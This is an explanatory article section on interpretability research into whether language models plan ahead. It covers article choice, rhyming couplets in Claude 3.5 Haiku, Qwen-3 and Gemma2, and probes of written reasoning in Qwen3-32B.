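The results in the table are for instruction-tuned models. The base models did slightly better on "an", but none of them, up to 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "is", while the instruction-tuned models with 8 and 14 billion parameters did. Size alone therefore can't explain the base models' failure. Hanna and Ameisen point out that instruction tuning puts more emphasis on mathematics, but we can't tell whether its data or its training method made the difference. These tests also don't show memorisation, because they don't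 measure how well the models predict their own training text.

Results in other languages were mixed. In Spanish, no model chose the less common article "la" in more than 60 per cent of the cases that needed it, and altering the few planning features had little effect. In Chinese, where a measure word comes before the noun, swapping planning features between ten examples produced the intended measure word up to 52 per cent of the time.

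### Planned rhymes

An article is only one token away from its noun, whereas a rhyme can affect a whole line. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line, about a man who sees a carrot, ends in "grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that when a model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers had expected the model to write word by word and find a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the middle of the line as well as its last word. When they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the new line ended with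 the injected word in 70 per cent of cases.

This is strong evidence of both forward and backward planning in at least some poems. But the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Maar and colleagues add that nobody outside the company can reproduce the experiment, because the model is closed.

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in Qwen-3. The larger models stored the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, and altering it led to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the models seemed to use this sound mainly near the end of the second line, when features for an approaching line end caused them to retrieve it. The words in between also changed, but those changes didn't make the new rhyme more likely. While the researchers kept the new rhyme active, the models were just as likely to produce it after the original words as after the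 altered ones.

Maar and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion with a different test. They shifted the state of one token at the end of a couplet's first line from one rhyme towards another. In an example from Gemma2 9B, this changed the second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They then removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. All 23 models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have contained clues to it.

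Removing the first line probably makes this test more sensitive than Hanna and Ameisen's, in which the rhyme was still active inside the model and could hide a small contribution made by the words in between. But a shared topic could explain some of the effect. Lines ending in "-ight" may often be about night or light, and a second line on the same topic would make "light" likely even if the model hadn't planned the rhyme. In both studies, planning was weaker in smaller models.

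Neither the article nor the rhyme tests Bachmann and Nagarajan's conjecture about stories, where the later event can be many pages away.

### Looking ahead during written reasoning

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, looked for longer-range planning in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. On 12 tasks, they trained probes to predict the final answer from the model's state at each point in the reasoning. The models were Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning.

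On tasks that require many steps, the probes were close to chance until the last one or two steps. In a parity task, where the model determines whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times, accuracy stayed around 50 per cent until the model reached the final digit, then rose above 90 per cent. On simpler tasks, the probes detected a rough signal of the answer early but became reliable only near the end. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models have a "myopic horizon", meaning their internal states mostly support the next step.

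A probe can fail even when the model has the information, because the model could store it in a form the probe can't read. But these models also performed at chance on parity when they had to answer without written steps, so they probably hadn't worked out the answer in advance.

This lack of foresight may only mean that the task doesn't require planning. The next step of a parity count depends only on the count so far, so the model gains nothing by knowing the final answer early. Nor does it gain anything when deciding whether two points lie on the same loop, because each point has only one outgoing edge and the model can follow the edges without making a choice. In a path-star graph, however, the model can't choose the first node correctly without knowing where the path ends.

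Small models seem to look further ahead when the task requires it. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compares models trained on artificial grammars with models trained to find paths, measuring how much their internal states reveal about later tokens. This information faded quickly with distance for the grammars but remained comparatively high for long paths, whether the models were trained with next-token or multi-token prediction. The measurements detect information about later tokens but don't show that the models used it to choose their first step.
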